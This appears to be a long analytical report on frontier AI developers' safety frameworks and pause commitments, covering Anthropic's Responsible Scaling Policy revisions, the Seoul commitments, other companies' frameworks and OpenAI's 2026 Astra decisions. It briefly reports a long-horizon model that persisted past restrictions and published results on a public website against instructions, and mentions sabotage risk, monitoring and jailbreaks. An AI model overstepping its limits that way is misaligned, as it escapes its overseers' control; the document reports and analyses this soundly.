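By then Anthropic had made some smaller changes. Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2 relaxed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it. The new version excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the weapons danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that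 defeats the safeguards) than through theft.

### The one clear use of the rule

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, but it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Under version 2, that was enough to require the safeguards. They included classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and tighter security around the model's weights.

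The episode is good evidence that the policy changed what the company did. Holden Karnofsky, the advocate of if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. He believes that the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without a policy like this one, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. But the decision did not show whether the company would have kept its pledge to pause by holding a finished model off the market for months. The safeguards were ready, and Anthropic (2026) later judged that their cost had been reasonable.

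By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, but this did not establish how dangerous they were. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and admitted that it had expected the thresholds to be much clearer.

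Another threshold, in the later editions of version 2, was harder to assess. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole scheme.

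### Version 3.0 and its three scenarios

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the language that had implied a pause. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. The first category included keeping its ASL-3 protections. More demanding measures, such as security strong enough to resist theft by most states, became recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

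In place of the pledge, the company promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it described as "not hard commitments". Anthropic could also now justify going ahead with a dangerous model partly by arguing that rivals' models were dangerous too. If it made that argument, it would have to compare its safeguards with theirs, acknowledge the overall risk, and describe what it had done to encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role in the decision, the board and the trust would both have to approve the report.

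A promise to delay remains only in Appendix A, where it depends on competitors. Two of the appendix's three scenarios involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defined as one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. For the time being, Anthropic would test only for AI research, by asking whether the model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

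| Scenario | Conditions | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment as needed, unless it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and delay as needed until it can |
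| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is a significant improvement on its own, and it could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

If Anthropic were level with a rival whose safeguards were poor, and its own were not ready, nothing in the appendix would require a delay. Anthropic would not be clearly in the lead, not all its competitors would be careful, and the rival would have no better safeguard to copy. Yet this is close to the situation the company gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. Even a company slightly ahead of its rivals would be free to continue. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic could now be the first to reach a dangerous threshold. The 2024 footnote had released it only if a careless rival had crossed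 one or was about to.

Uncertainty also now favours going ahead. Version 2 required Anthropic to assume the worst if it was unsure about its own model. Under Appendix A, Anthropic does not have to delay if it is unsure about its rivals, because both scenarios that require a delay depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence. Much of that evidence would concern rivals' unreleased models, and Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic would find it very hard to know how capable those models are or how well their developers protect them.

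The appendix does not define "soon", a "significant" lead or a strong argument. It names no one outside Anthropic to judge whether these terms are met. Anthropic writes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

The terms for resuming are weakest when Anthropic is in the lead, because its obligation to delay then depends on a lead that shrinks as it waits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic is six months ahead and needs nine months to finish its safeguards. If it delays for six months and a rival catches up, Anthropic may resume with three months of safety work left. The obligation lasts longer if every competitor is careful, but one careless competitor is enough to end it.

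Karnofsky described the appendix as a way to signal intentions rather than a serious attempt to solve the coordination problem. He did not want commitments that might force a costly pause that nobody inside or outside the company thought was a good idea.

### The revisions after version 3.0

After readers pointed out unclear wording, Anthropic added in version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, that it remained free to pause in cases the policy did not cover. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still in force in August, contains the sentence about "strongly" considering a pause. The addition corrects the impression that Anthropic would delay only in the listed cases. It adds no commitment, because it specifies no trigger and the company promises only to consider a pause.

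Version 3.2 let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and required the trust's approval of the reviewers. Version 3.4, however, guaranteed that at least 200 employees would see a report without redactions, instead of everyone with regular clearance.

Anthropic also redefined "highly capable", which determines when the two delay scenarios can apply. Under version 3.4, a model meets the definition if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The definition also applies if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling is a demanding standard, because if effective compute normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Even a dramatic speedup from AI tools does not count if other factors have slowed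 progress by as much.

Anthropic said it wanted to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which had proved hard to define. That aim is reasonable, but the change shows that the company can move the trigger for a delay without rewording the promise to delay.

### The case for dropping the pledge

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company may not make the world safer, because the danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence policy. In the credibility test, this means that B (the benefit of stopping) shrinks when rivals carry on and could become negative. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead",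 according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Slashdot also reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the board approved the new policy unanimously.

The higher safety levels were making the problem urgent. Anthropic had never fully defined them, but Karnofsky reports that people generally understood them to require protecting the model's weights from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to secure the weights in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. RAND, an American research institute, had described its own highest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the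 higher levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

The old rule also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that such a finding would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. If the company avoided such a finding, the public could get a misleading picture of the danger. The incentive may not matter much when the evidence is clear, but when it is ambiguous, staff could nearly always find a defensible reason to say that a model had not crossed the threshold. The decision about Claude Opus 4.6 left plenty of room for this, although nothing suggests that anyone took advantage of it. Karnofsky argues that a Risk Report will be more honest if no particular conclusion brings a severe penalty.

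This is the better of the two arguments, because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's claim that the world needs the company at the frontier. But it applies to any stopping condition whose author also judges whether it has been met, so it is as much a reason to find another judge as to drop the condition. Anthropic itself writes that third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. The incentive also remains in version 3, where declaring a model "highly capable" can still bring a delay or an outside review.

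The collective-action argument holds only if Anthropic is right that rivals would carry on, that their models would be more dangerous than its own, and that the influence it lost by stopping would outweigh the danger it removed. The company offered no estimate of any of these. It also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

### What a pause might have achieved

Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously. It might have prompted others to act, easing the collective-action problem that Anthropic cited as its reason not to pause. They doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect if it found the danger unacceptably high and then justified going ahead. The theory of costly signals supports their view, since a pause could cost Anthropic months of sales and a report costs little.

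Karnofsky expected the opposite reaction. He thought that in the political climate of early 2026, a company that paused alone would look deluded and alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also argued that a competitor who is winning is in the best position to propose a draw. He does not rule out a lone pause in future, and he has written a private document on the circumstances that might justify one. Neither side gave an example of a frontier developer that had paused alone, so both are guessing how officials and rivals would respond.

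A fixed threshold can also alert people to danger when a series of reports may not. Mowshowitz quotes Chris Painter of METR, who told TIME he was concerned about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger increases gradually without any single moment that sets off alarms. Karnofsky argues that such a moment was unlikely to come at the right time. He thinks it was a mistake to imagine a threshold early enough for companies to stop before their models became dangerous, yet late enough for the evidence to persuade governments.

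Other companies may copy the retreat. Williams and Freund note that many of them modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If Anthropic now calls pausing alone unrealistic, those companies have an excuse to weaken their own promises, and they may do so without adopting the new reports.

The replacement also relies heavily on Anthropic's account of itself. The company sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or if the trust asks for it. Williams and Freund suggest modest promises the company could have made unconditionally, such as minimum spending on its safety goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability. They also say a company that blames the collective-action problem should campaign harder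 for regulation. In June 2026, Anthropic began to say publicly how it might slow down along with others.

Karnofsky admits that nobody yet knows whether the roadmap will motivate Anthropic as strongly as the threat of delay did. He argues that difficult but achievable goals work better than impossible ones. Anthropic's work on jailbreak defences supports this argument, because teams made a sustained effort to meet a standard they could reach. But they did so under the threat that the model would be held back if they failed, and the roadmap contains no such threat.

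### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change and came to see it more favourably. They compare three things Anthropic could have done:

- Keep the pledge and pause if its safeguards were not ready. By its own account, Anthropic would then have fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research.
- Keep the pledge and use the escape clause when the time came. This would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little to the danger, whether or not that was true.
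- Drop the pledge, explain why, and add other measures.

They prefer the last, because they think honesty about constraints is better than promises the company would not keep. They were less worried than some other critics about losing the pledge, because it already had an escape clause and they had thought Anthropic unlikely to pause anyway. Someone who had expected a pause would see a greater loss.

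The objection to the escape clause also applies, though less strongly, to version 3.0. Anthropic may still defend a dangerous model by comparing it with its rivals' models, so it still has a reason to claim that it is adding little to the danger. Version 3.0 is better because Anthropic must now acknowledge how great the overall danger is and get approval from the board and the trust if its defence relies heavily on the comparison.

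The list also omits an option that Karnofsky considered, in which Anthropic would have kept the pledge and published the new policy as its plan for when the escape clause applied. He did not think this would obviously have been wrong, but on balance he opposed it. Answering a separate question, he argued that Anthropic could not combine the new roadmap with the old commitments, because safety teams needed to know whether to work on achievable goals or on whatever would make the danger very low. The company could have addressed that by changing its internal priorities while keeping the public promise until a rival gave it a reason to invoke the exception.

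### What had Anthropic promised?

Much of the anger came from people who believed Anthropic had bound itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Some also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. These conversations were private, so outsiders have only his word for what people said.

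Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the relevant sentence in bold and accused the critic of not having read the document. After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. His reply allows that reading, but the critic had asked when the company would actually pause, and Hubinger answered as though the policy settled the question.

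Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded more, writing that the text of version 1.0 and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 did. He thought this showed poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He also accepted that the policy had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety.

Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it adopted the policy, and even Habryka agrees that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent. Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never one of his main aims. He wanted such policies to push companies into better safety work and to give governments a basis for regulation. Both METR's original proposal and his own 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment discussed escape clauses. He has also said he was surprised to have seen so little specific evidence of who promised what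 to whom. Still, he wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

His reply defends his own record well, but Anthropic's less well. Version 1.0 had no escape clause for Anthropic to use if rivals rushed ahead, and METR published its suggestion for such a clause a week after that version took effect. Anthropic limited its exception to an extreme emergency and wrote that rivals' dangerous models would not excuse its own. It also promised to arrange its finances for a pause. People who concluded in 2023 that Anthropic was promising to pause alone if necessary had read the policy correctly.

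That reading stopped being accurate in October 2024, and people who overlooked footnote 18 thought the promise was firmer than it was. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the pledge because it expected a careless rival to cross a threshold and did not want to be bound when that happened. The footnote does not cover this removal, because Anthropic did not claim that a rival had already crossed one.

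People could also be mistaken about how long the promise would last. Every version allowed the board to change the policy, so Anthropic was entitled to change the pledge, and it did so openly and before any model required a pause. It had admitted some small lapses in 2024, such as finishing a set of tests three days late, but there is no evidence in the record that it trained or released a model when its own rules required it to stop. Yet the company had led people to expect incremental changes, and some of its employees had spoken as though the pledge were fixed. According to Thomas, from January 2025 staff could read early discussions of something like version 3. Four months later, the summary of version 2.2 still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

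Anthropic therefore complied with its policy but broke a real promise, which it made in 2023 and withdrew when keeping it began to look like a major sacrifice. People misread how easily the company could do this, and it did little to correct them.

Karnofsky started pushing for the change in February 2025 and describes a long and laborious process. Some people trusted the company less afterwards. Habryka thought the old policy unworkable and agreed that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company held to account for having made the promise. When Thomas wrote soon afterwards that Anthropic was "committed" to the new reports, Habryka objected to the word and suggested saying that the company was "intending" to publish them.

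## The Seoul promise and the frameworks of other companies

Eight months after Anthropic published its pledge to pause, it and fifteen other organisations made a looser promise of the same kind. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the sixteen developers agreed to publish safety frameworks for severe risks by the next summit, in France. They also promised that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below a threshold.

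### What the sixteen signed

Nine of the sixteen were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies joined later, according to METR.

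Each signatory sets its own thresholds, which mark the point where a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. The company should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and should explain its choice with examples. It may define a threshold by a model's abilities, its estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting where people will use it. It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold, but the text does not require that anyone outside the company be able to do so.

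Suppose two signatories build identical models that give a novice substantial help in making a known chemical weapon, and neither can find adequate safeguards. The first has set its threshold at substantial help, so it has to stop. The second has set its threshold at help that the novice could not get elsewhere, so it may go ahead without breaking the promise if similar help is available from other sources.

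The company itself also assesses whether the remaining risk is below its threshold, and goes ahead only if it decides that it is. The extreme clause applies when safeguards "cannot be applied", which is harder to establish than that they are not ready. The commitments contain no exception for a company whose rival has gone ahead. However, a signatory could still escape a promise to halt by changing its approach, which the commitments allow as the science develops, provided it publishes the change and its reasons.

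In its press release summary, the UK government said the companies would not develop or deploy models if they could not sufficiently mitigate the risks. The summary did not mention that each company would decide what was sufficient.

Twelve of the twenty eventual signatories had published a framework by late 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The deadline was in February 2025, and the commitments set no penalty for missing it.

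### Five frameworks compared

The companies that published frameworks had to turn the Seoul clause into their own rules. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built on "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk if Google took no precautions. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) starts with catastrophic outcomes and then identifies "threat scenarios", the sequences of events that could cause them. xAI published the latest version of its framework on 30 June 2026. For Microsoft and Amazon, the table uses the clauses that METR quoted in December 2025.

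| Company | Trigger | Action | Judge | Escape clause | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model reaches a listed capability level and the risk left after safeguards is not acceptable | No external release, and no high-risk internal use if the danger comes from AI research ability or misalignment; no explicit halt to development | "The appropriate governance function" | Weaker safeguards on similar public models can count in favour of release; security need only match that of similar models | The same body finds the remaining risk acceptable |
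| Meta | Continued development "could substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, or deployment could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | "Proceed" with development or deployment only if conditions are met | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | No exception for rivals in the threshold rules; security for the weights only as far as "commercially practicable" | Safeguards "defined, implemented and validated" |
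| xAI | Risks are not acceptable, or a running system would "materially and unjustifiably" make a risk more likely | "Will only proceed" if risks are acceptable; "may temporarily fully shut down" a running system | xAI, with no named official in these clauses | The words "may" and "unjustifiably" | Acceptable risks, or "a more targeted response" than a shutdown |
| Microsoft | A risk that Microsoft "cannot sufficiently mitigate" | "Will pause development and deployment" | Microsoft, with no named official in the clause | None in the clause | Mitigation practices "evolve to meet the risk" |
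| Amazon | Tests put the model at or above a critical threshold, and safeguards do not adequately reduce the risk | "Will not deploy" | Amazon, with no named official in the clause | None in the clause | Amazon has "identified and implemented" further safeguards |

Microsoft's clause is the most firmly worded about what the company will do, but one of the vaguest about when. Other parts of its framework make the condition somewhat clearer. Microsoft rates each model's dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical, and aims to keep the risk at medium once safeguards are in place. This implies that Microsoft would pause if safeguards could not bring a model's risk down from high, but the company itself decides whether they can.

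Amazon is more specific about what would stop a release, but it promises nothing about development. If a model were too dangerous to sell, Amazon could still use it internally and train a stronger one.

In December 2025, METR found no condition for halting development in xAI's policy. The new version has one that is almost identical to a passage in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI's shutdown clause is the only one in the table about a system already in use. However, under this clause xAI "may" switch off its own system, which it could do anyway, so the clause does not commit xAI to anything.

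xAI used to be more precise. Under the version dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) would accept the risk of deployment if its model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Outsiders could repeat the second test but not the first, which used an internal set of questions. The figures also show that a precise condition can be undemanding, since a model with a dishonesty rate of 49 percent would have passed. The rules on accepting risk in the June 2026 version contain no figures, and xAI now makes an overall judgement on the available evidence.

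Only Meta's row identifies the people who decide. Both are company executives, and one supervises the other, but an employee or a legislator would at least know whom to ask. Google's phrase is much less specific. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a member of GovAI, welcomes the new version overall but objects that Google does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

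### Counting clauses and grading them

METR counted eight policies with conditions for halting development, but it did not grade how strong those conditions were, so the count makes the companies look more alike than they are. G42 says it must pause work on a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required level of security. NVIDIA refers only to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Google DeepMind was counted for a passage that describes when risk is acceptable for further development but does not state what happens when it isn't.

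Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the organisation SaferAI, graded the same twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the paper gives a score, the supporting quotations, the reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

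Their ideal framework resembles an if-then commitment with numbers in it. The company states the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then pairs each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards, and explains why meeting that standard keeps the risk within the limit. If the company cannot meet the standard, it pauses development or deployment until it can.

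Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps, including pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

These marks are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues also scored documents rather than conduct, and checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality, so a careful company with a thin policy would score badly. But they calculated that a company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

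Stelling and colleagues also criticised companies that measure risk relative to their competitors, because this could lower standards across the industry. Under Google's rules, if one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, a second can reason that its own model, with only slightly better safeguards, adds little danger, and a third can then point to both. Each may be right about the danger it adds, yet the public ends up with three poorly protected models where a fixed standard would have allowed none. Google defends its approach by arguing that some precautions do society much less good unless every developer of similar models adopts them. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pledge.

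### Did four companies weaken their pledges?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, lists among its main findings that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached red lines. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave seven outside experts evidence on nine companies, collected up to 3 June 2026. The experts graded each company in six areas, guided by 37 indicators. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". The companies' own texts support the claim about weakened pledges to different degrees.

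For Anthropic it is accurate, since version 3.0 of its policy removed the pledge and made the remaining promises to delay depend on competitors.

It is mostly accurate for Google DeepMind. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) said that if a model reached the warning level in tests before the safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or else "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, to keep the model from crossing a critical level unprotected. Version 3.1 has no such sentence. Google must have adequate safeguards against misuse before external release, but not to continue development. The same exemption applies to models that can accelerate AI research, and METR's quotation from version 3.0 does not include it.

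The only requirement left for development is to protect the weights, which Google can do by matching the security of similar models. In 2024 Google aimed to run its tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It now runs the full assessment before a new model's first external release, when much of the development is over, and lighter checks on later versions. Google has clearly retreated on halting development, though it never promised to pause whatever happened, because the original sentence gave it an alternative.

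The charge fits Meta least well. In the first version of its framework, Meta (2025) wrote that it would "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and it could not mitigate the risk. A model reached that threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The second version replaces the label "Stop development" with "Develop with Mitigations". A reader who compared only those labels would agree with the index.

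The second version made the underlying rules stricter. The first version applied only if a model uniquely enabled an attack, meaning that the attackers could not carry it out without that model, and only if nobody could bring about the outcome "with existing tools and resources". Although this test did not mention rivals, it could have given Meta an escape clause. Once a rival had released a model with the same ability, Meta could have argued that its own model was no longer unique and the outcome no longer new. The second version instead judges whether an outcome is new by comparison with a world without general-purpose AI. It also calls for halting development if a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario during development, but it keeps the stricter "uniquely enable" test for deployment.

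Meta also tightened the terms for resuming development. Previously, if a model seemed to cross the threshold, Meta would pause and look for other obstacles that might still prevent the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add new scenarios to the framework and reassess the model, which might then fall below the threshold. Otherwise, development would stop until Meta had "identified" adequate safeguards. Meta must now also put those safeguards in place and validate them. One line of the new table sets a looser standard, that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", but the fuller explanation requires Meta to reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

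Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the change, called the new version "more rigorous". That description fits the text on halting better than the index's does. This compares only what the two versions promise, because nobody has yet seen Meta apply either one to a model at the critical threshold.

OpenAI's case is less clear. The version of its framework that METR quoted in December 2025 still required the company to "halt further development" of a model at its highest threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. That wording alone does not support the charge, although OpenAI's chief executive could accept any remaining risk. The index recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse their retreat on pausing, but it makes no such recommendation for OpenAI or Meta.

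A company that breaks a promise can still get a grade at least as good as one that never made it. Anthropic still got the highest grade for its safety framework, a B−. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had signed the Seoul commitments but published no full framework. Mistral got an F and Z.ai a D−. xAI got a D, but the experts used evidence from before its June framework.

### How much vagueness does uncertainty excuse?

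Companies defend flexible wording on the grounds that little is known about future models. Google writes that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, so its judgements will often be partly subjective. It adds that it cannot always tell in advance which safeguards a more advanced model will need. Meta said in 2025 that tests were not good enough to give definitive figures for how much a model helps an attacker. Microsoft defined its thresholds in words rather than numbers for the same reason.

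xAI's abandoned figures give this defence some support. The share of restricted questions that a model answers mostly measures how well it refuses, which is some way from whether a novice could build a weapon with its help. A company bound to that number might have withheld a harmless model or released a dangerous one.

Critics answer that a condition binds nobody if no outsider can check it. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical while the science is immature, but they conclude that the frameworks are better for helping companies improve their own practice than for letting others hold them to account. Outsiders often cannot predict what a company will do, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

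Both sides are partly right. Uncertainty is a good reason for a vague trigger, but a company doesn't need better tests to say who decides, who may overrule them and whom it will tell. Yet Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between the median score (20 percent) and the best available practice (75 percent) in governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described an executive responsible for risk in any detail, although Meta has since named its own officials.

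A developer can even make the lack of adequate tests a reason to halt. Magic, which develops coding models, committed to having adequate tests for dangerous abilities before its models passed set scores on ordinary benchmarks. If the models passed those scores first, Magic would halt further development until the tests were ready. Outsiders could check compliance fairly easily, at least if Magic published its benchmark scores, and the rule does not require anyone to predict how dangerous the next model will be.

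The wording of a framework matters more now that California can fine a large developer for violating its own. The maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues, who add that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. That is small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model, and the state would first have to establish a violation. It could not do so with xAI's shutdown clause, because a company that "may" shut down a system complies whether or not it does. A violation of a clause like Amazon's would be easier to establish, because the state could point to a test result above the threshold, safeguards that failed, and a model on sale anyway.

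## OpenAI's critical threshold and its training pauses of 2026

OpenAI's published policy required it to halt development if a model reached a level of danger called Critical and the company had not yet worked out suitable safeguards. A model named Astra reached that level, and OpenAI released it two days after saying so. OpenAI stopped or held back work on its most advanced models several times in 2026, mostly for other reasons.

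### The rule as written

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and accelerating AI research to the point where models improve themselves. A model counts as High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

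If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must keep it secure during development and may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

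A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks of every severity without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying a safeguard only means writing down what it must do, so a company that did so in advance would never have to halt. OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, which is more demanding, but it can meet this duty by stopping only the work that the safeguards do not yet cover.

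A Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Senior management makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. OpenAI allows the group to use "holistic judgment" as well as test scores. The group treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone may later find a better way to elicit its abilities.

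The framework also has an escape clause under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements for a kind of ability if another developer releases a High or Critical system of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2024 escape clause set no such minimum, although the minimum may still be low if the other developer's safeguards are weak.

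OpenAI's statements about Astra did not announce any such adjustment, so the company presumably made none. However, the framework also lets the advisory group consider the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The group does not have to disclose publicly how much this affected its decision.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one, but it did not make the update a condition of going ahead.

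### A pause the public heard about afterwards

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused internal access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. When the model met a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models had usually given up. It once published its results on a public website even though its instructions had limited it to an internal chat channel.

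OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed a small set of the earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing any of this.

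The framework did not require this pause. It lists a tendency to undermine safeguards as a subject for research, and if a model at High or Critical has that tendency, OpenAI must make its case for the safeguards strong enough to account for it. OpenAI did more than was required, but nobody outside the company could have known that a pause had begun or argued about when it should end.

### What "cannot rule out" changed

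OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use in which the model acted through software tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the news as a delay to the release, although the announcement gave no release date and mentioned no delay.

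The phrase "cannot rule out" sets a lower standard of evidence than a positive finding. Anthropic had applied a similar standard when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in 2025. OpenAI did not make its positive finding until 1 September, so waiting for it would have delayed the extra controls by 25 days.

The phrase still doesn't specify how small the chance of danger must be before a company has ruled it out. A developer that wanted to avoid acting could take the phrase to mean a chance below 20 percent, while its critics could take it to mean a chance below 1 percent.

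OpenAI also paired the lower standard with a milder action. The instruction to halt applies to models that have reached Critical. For models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach it, the framework requires additional safeguards during development, which is roughly what OpenAI provided. This pairing is sensible, since acting on weaker evidence is easier to justify when the action is less disruptive. But it means the finding never led OpenAI to stop Astra's development altogether.

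It is unclear whether the full halt ever applied. It would have lasted only until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards, and the announcement of 7 August already listed isolated testing environments, encryption of the model's weights and restrictions on its network access. If that list was the required standard, the obligation to halt ended as soon as it began, but OpenAI did not describe the list that way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, requires safeguards for critical capabilities to stop malicious people from using the model for attacks, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without authorisation. By then the company had already restarted its largest training run.

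### The August pause

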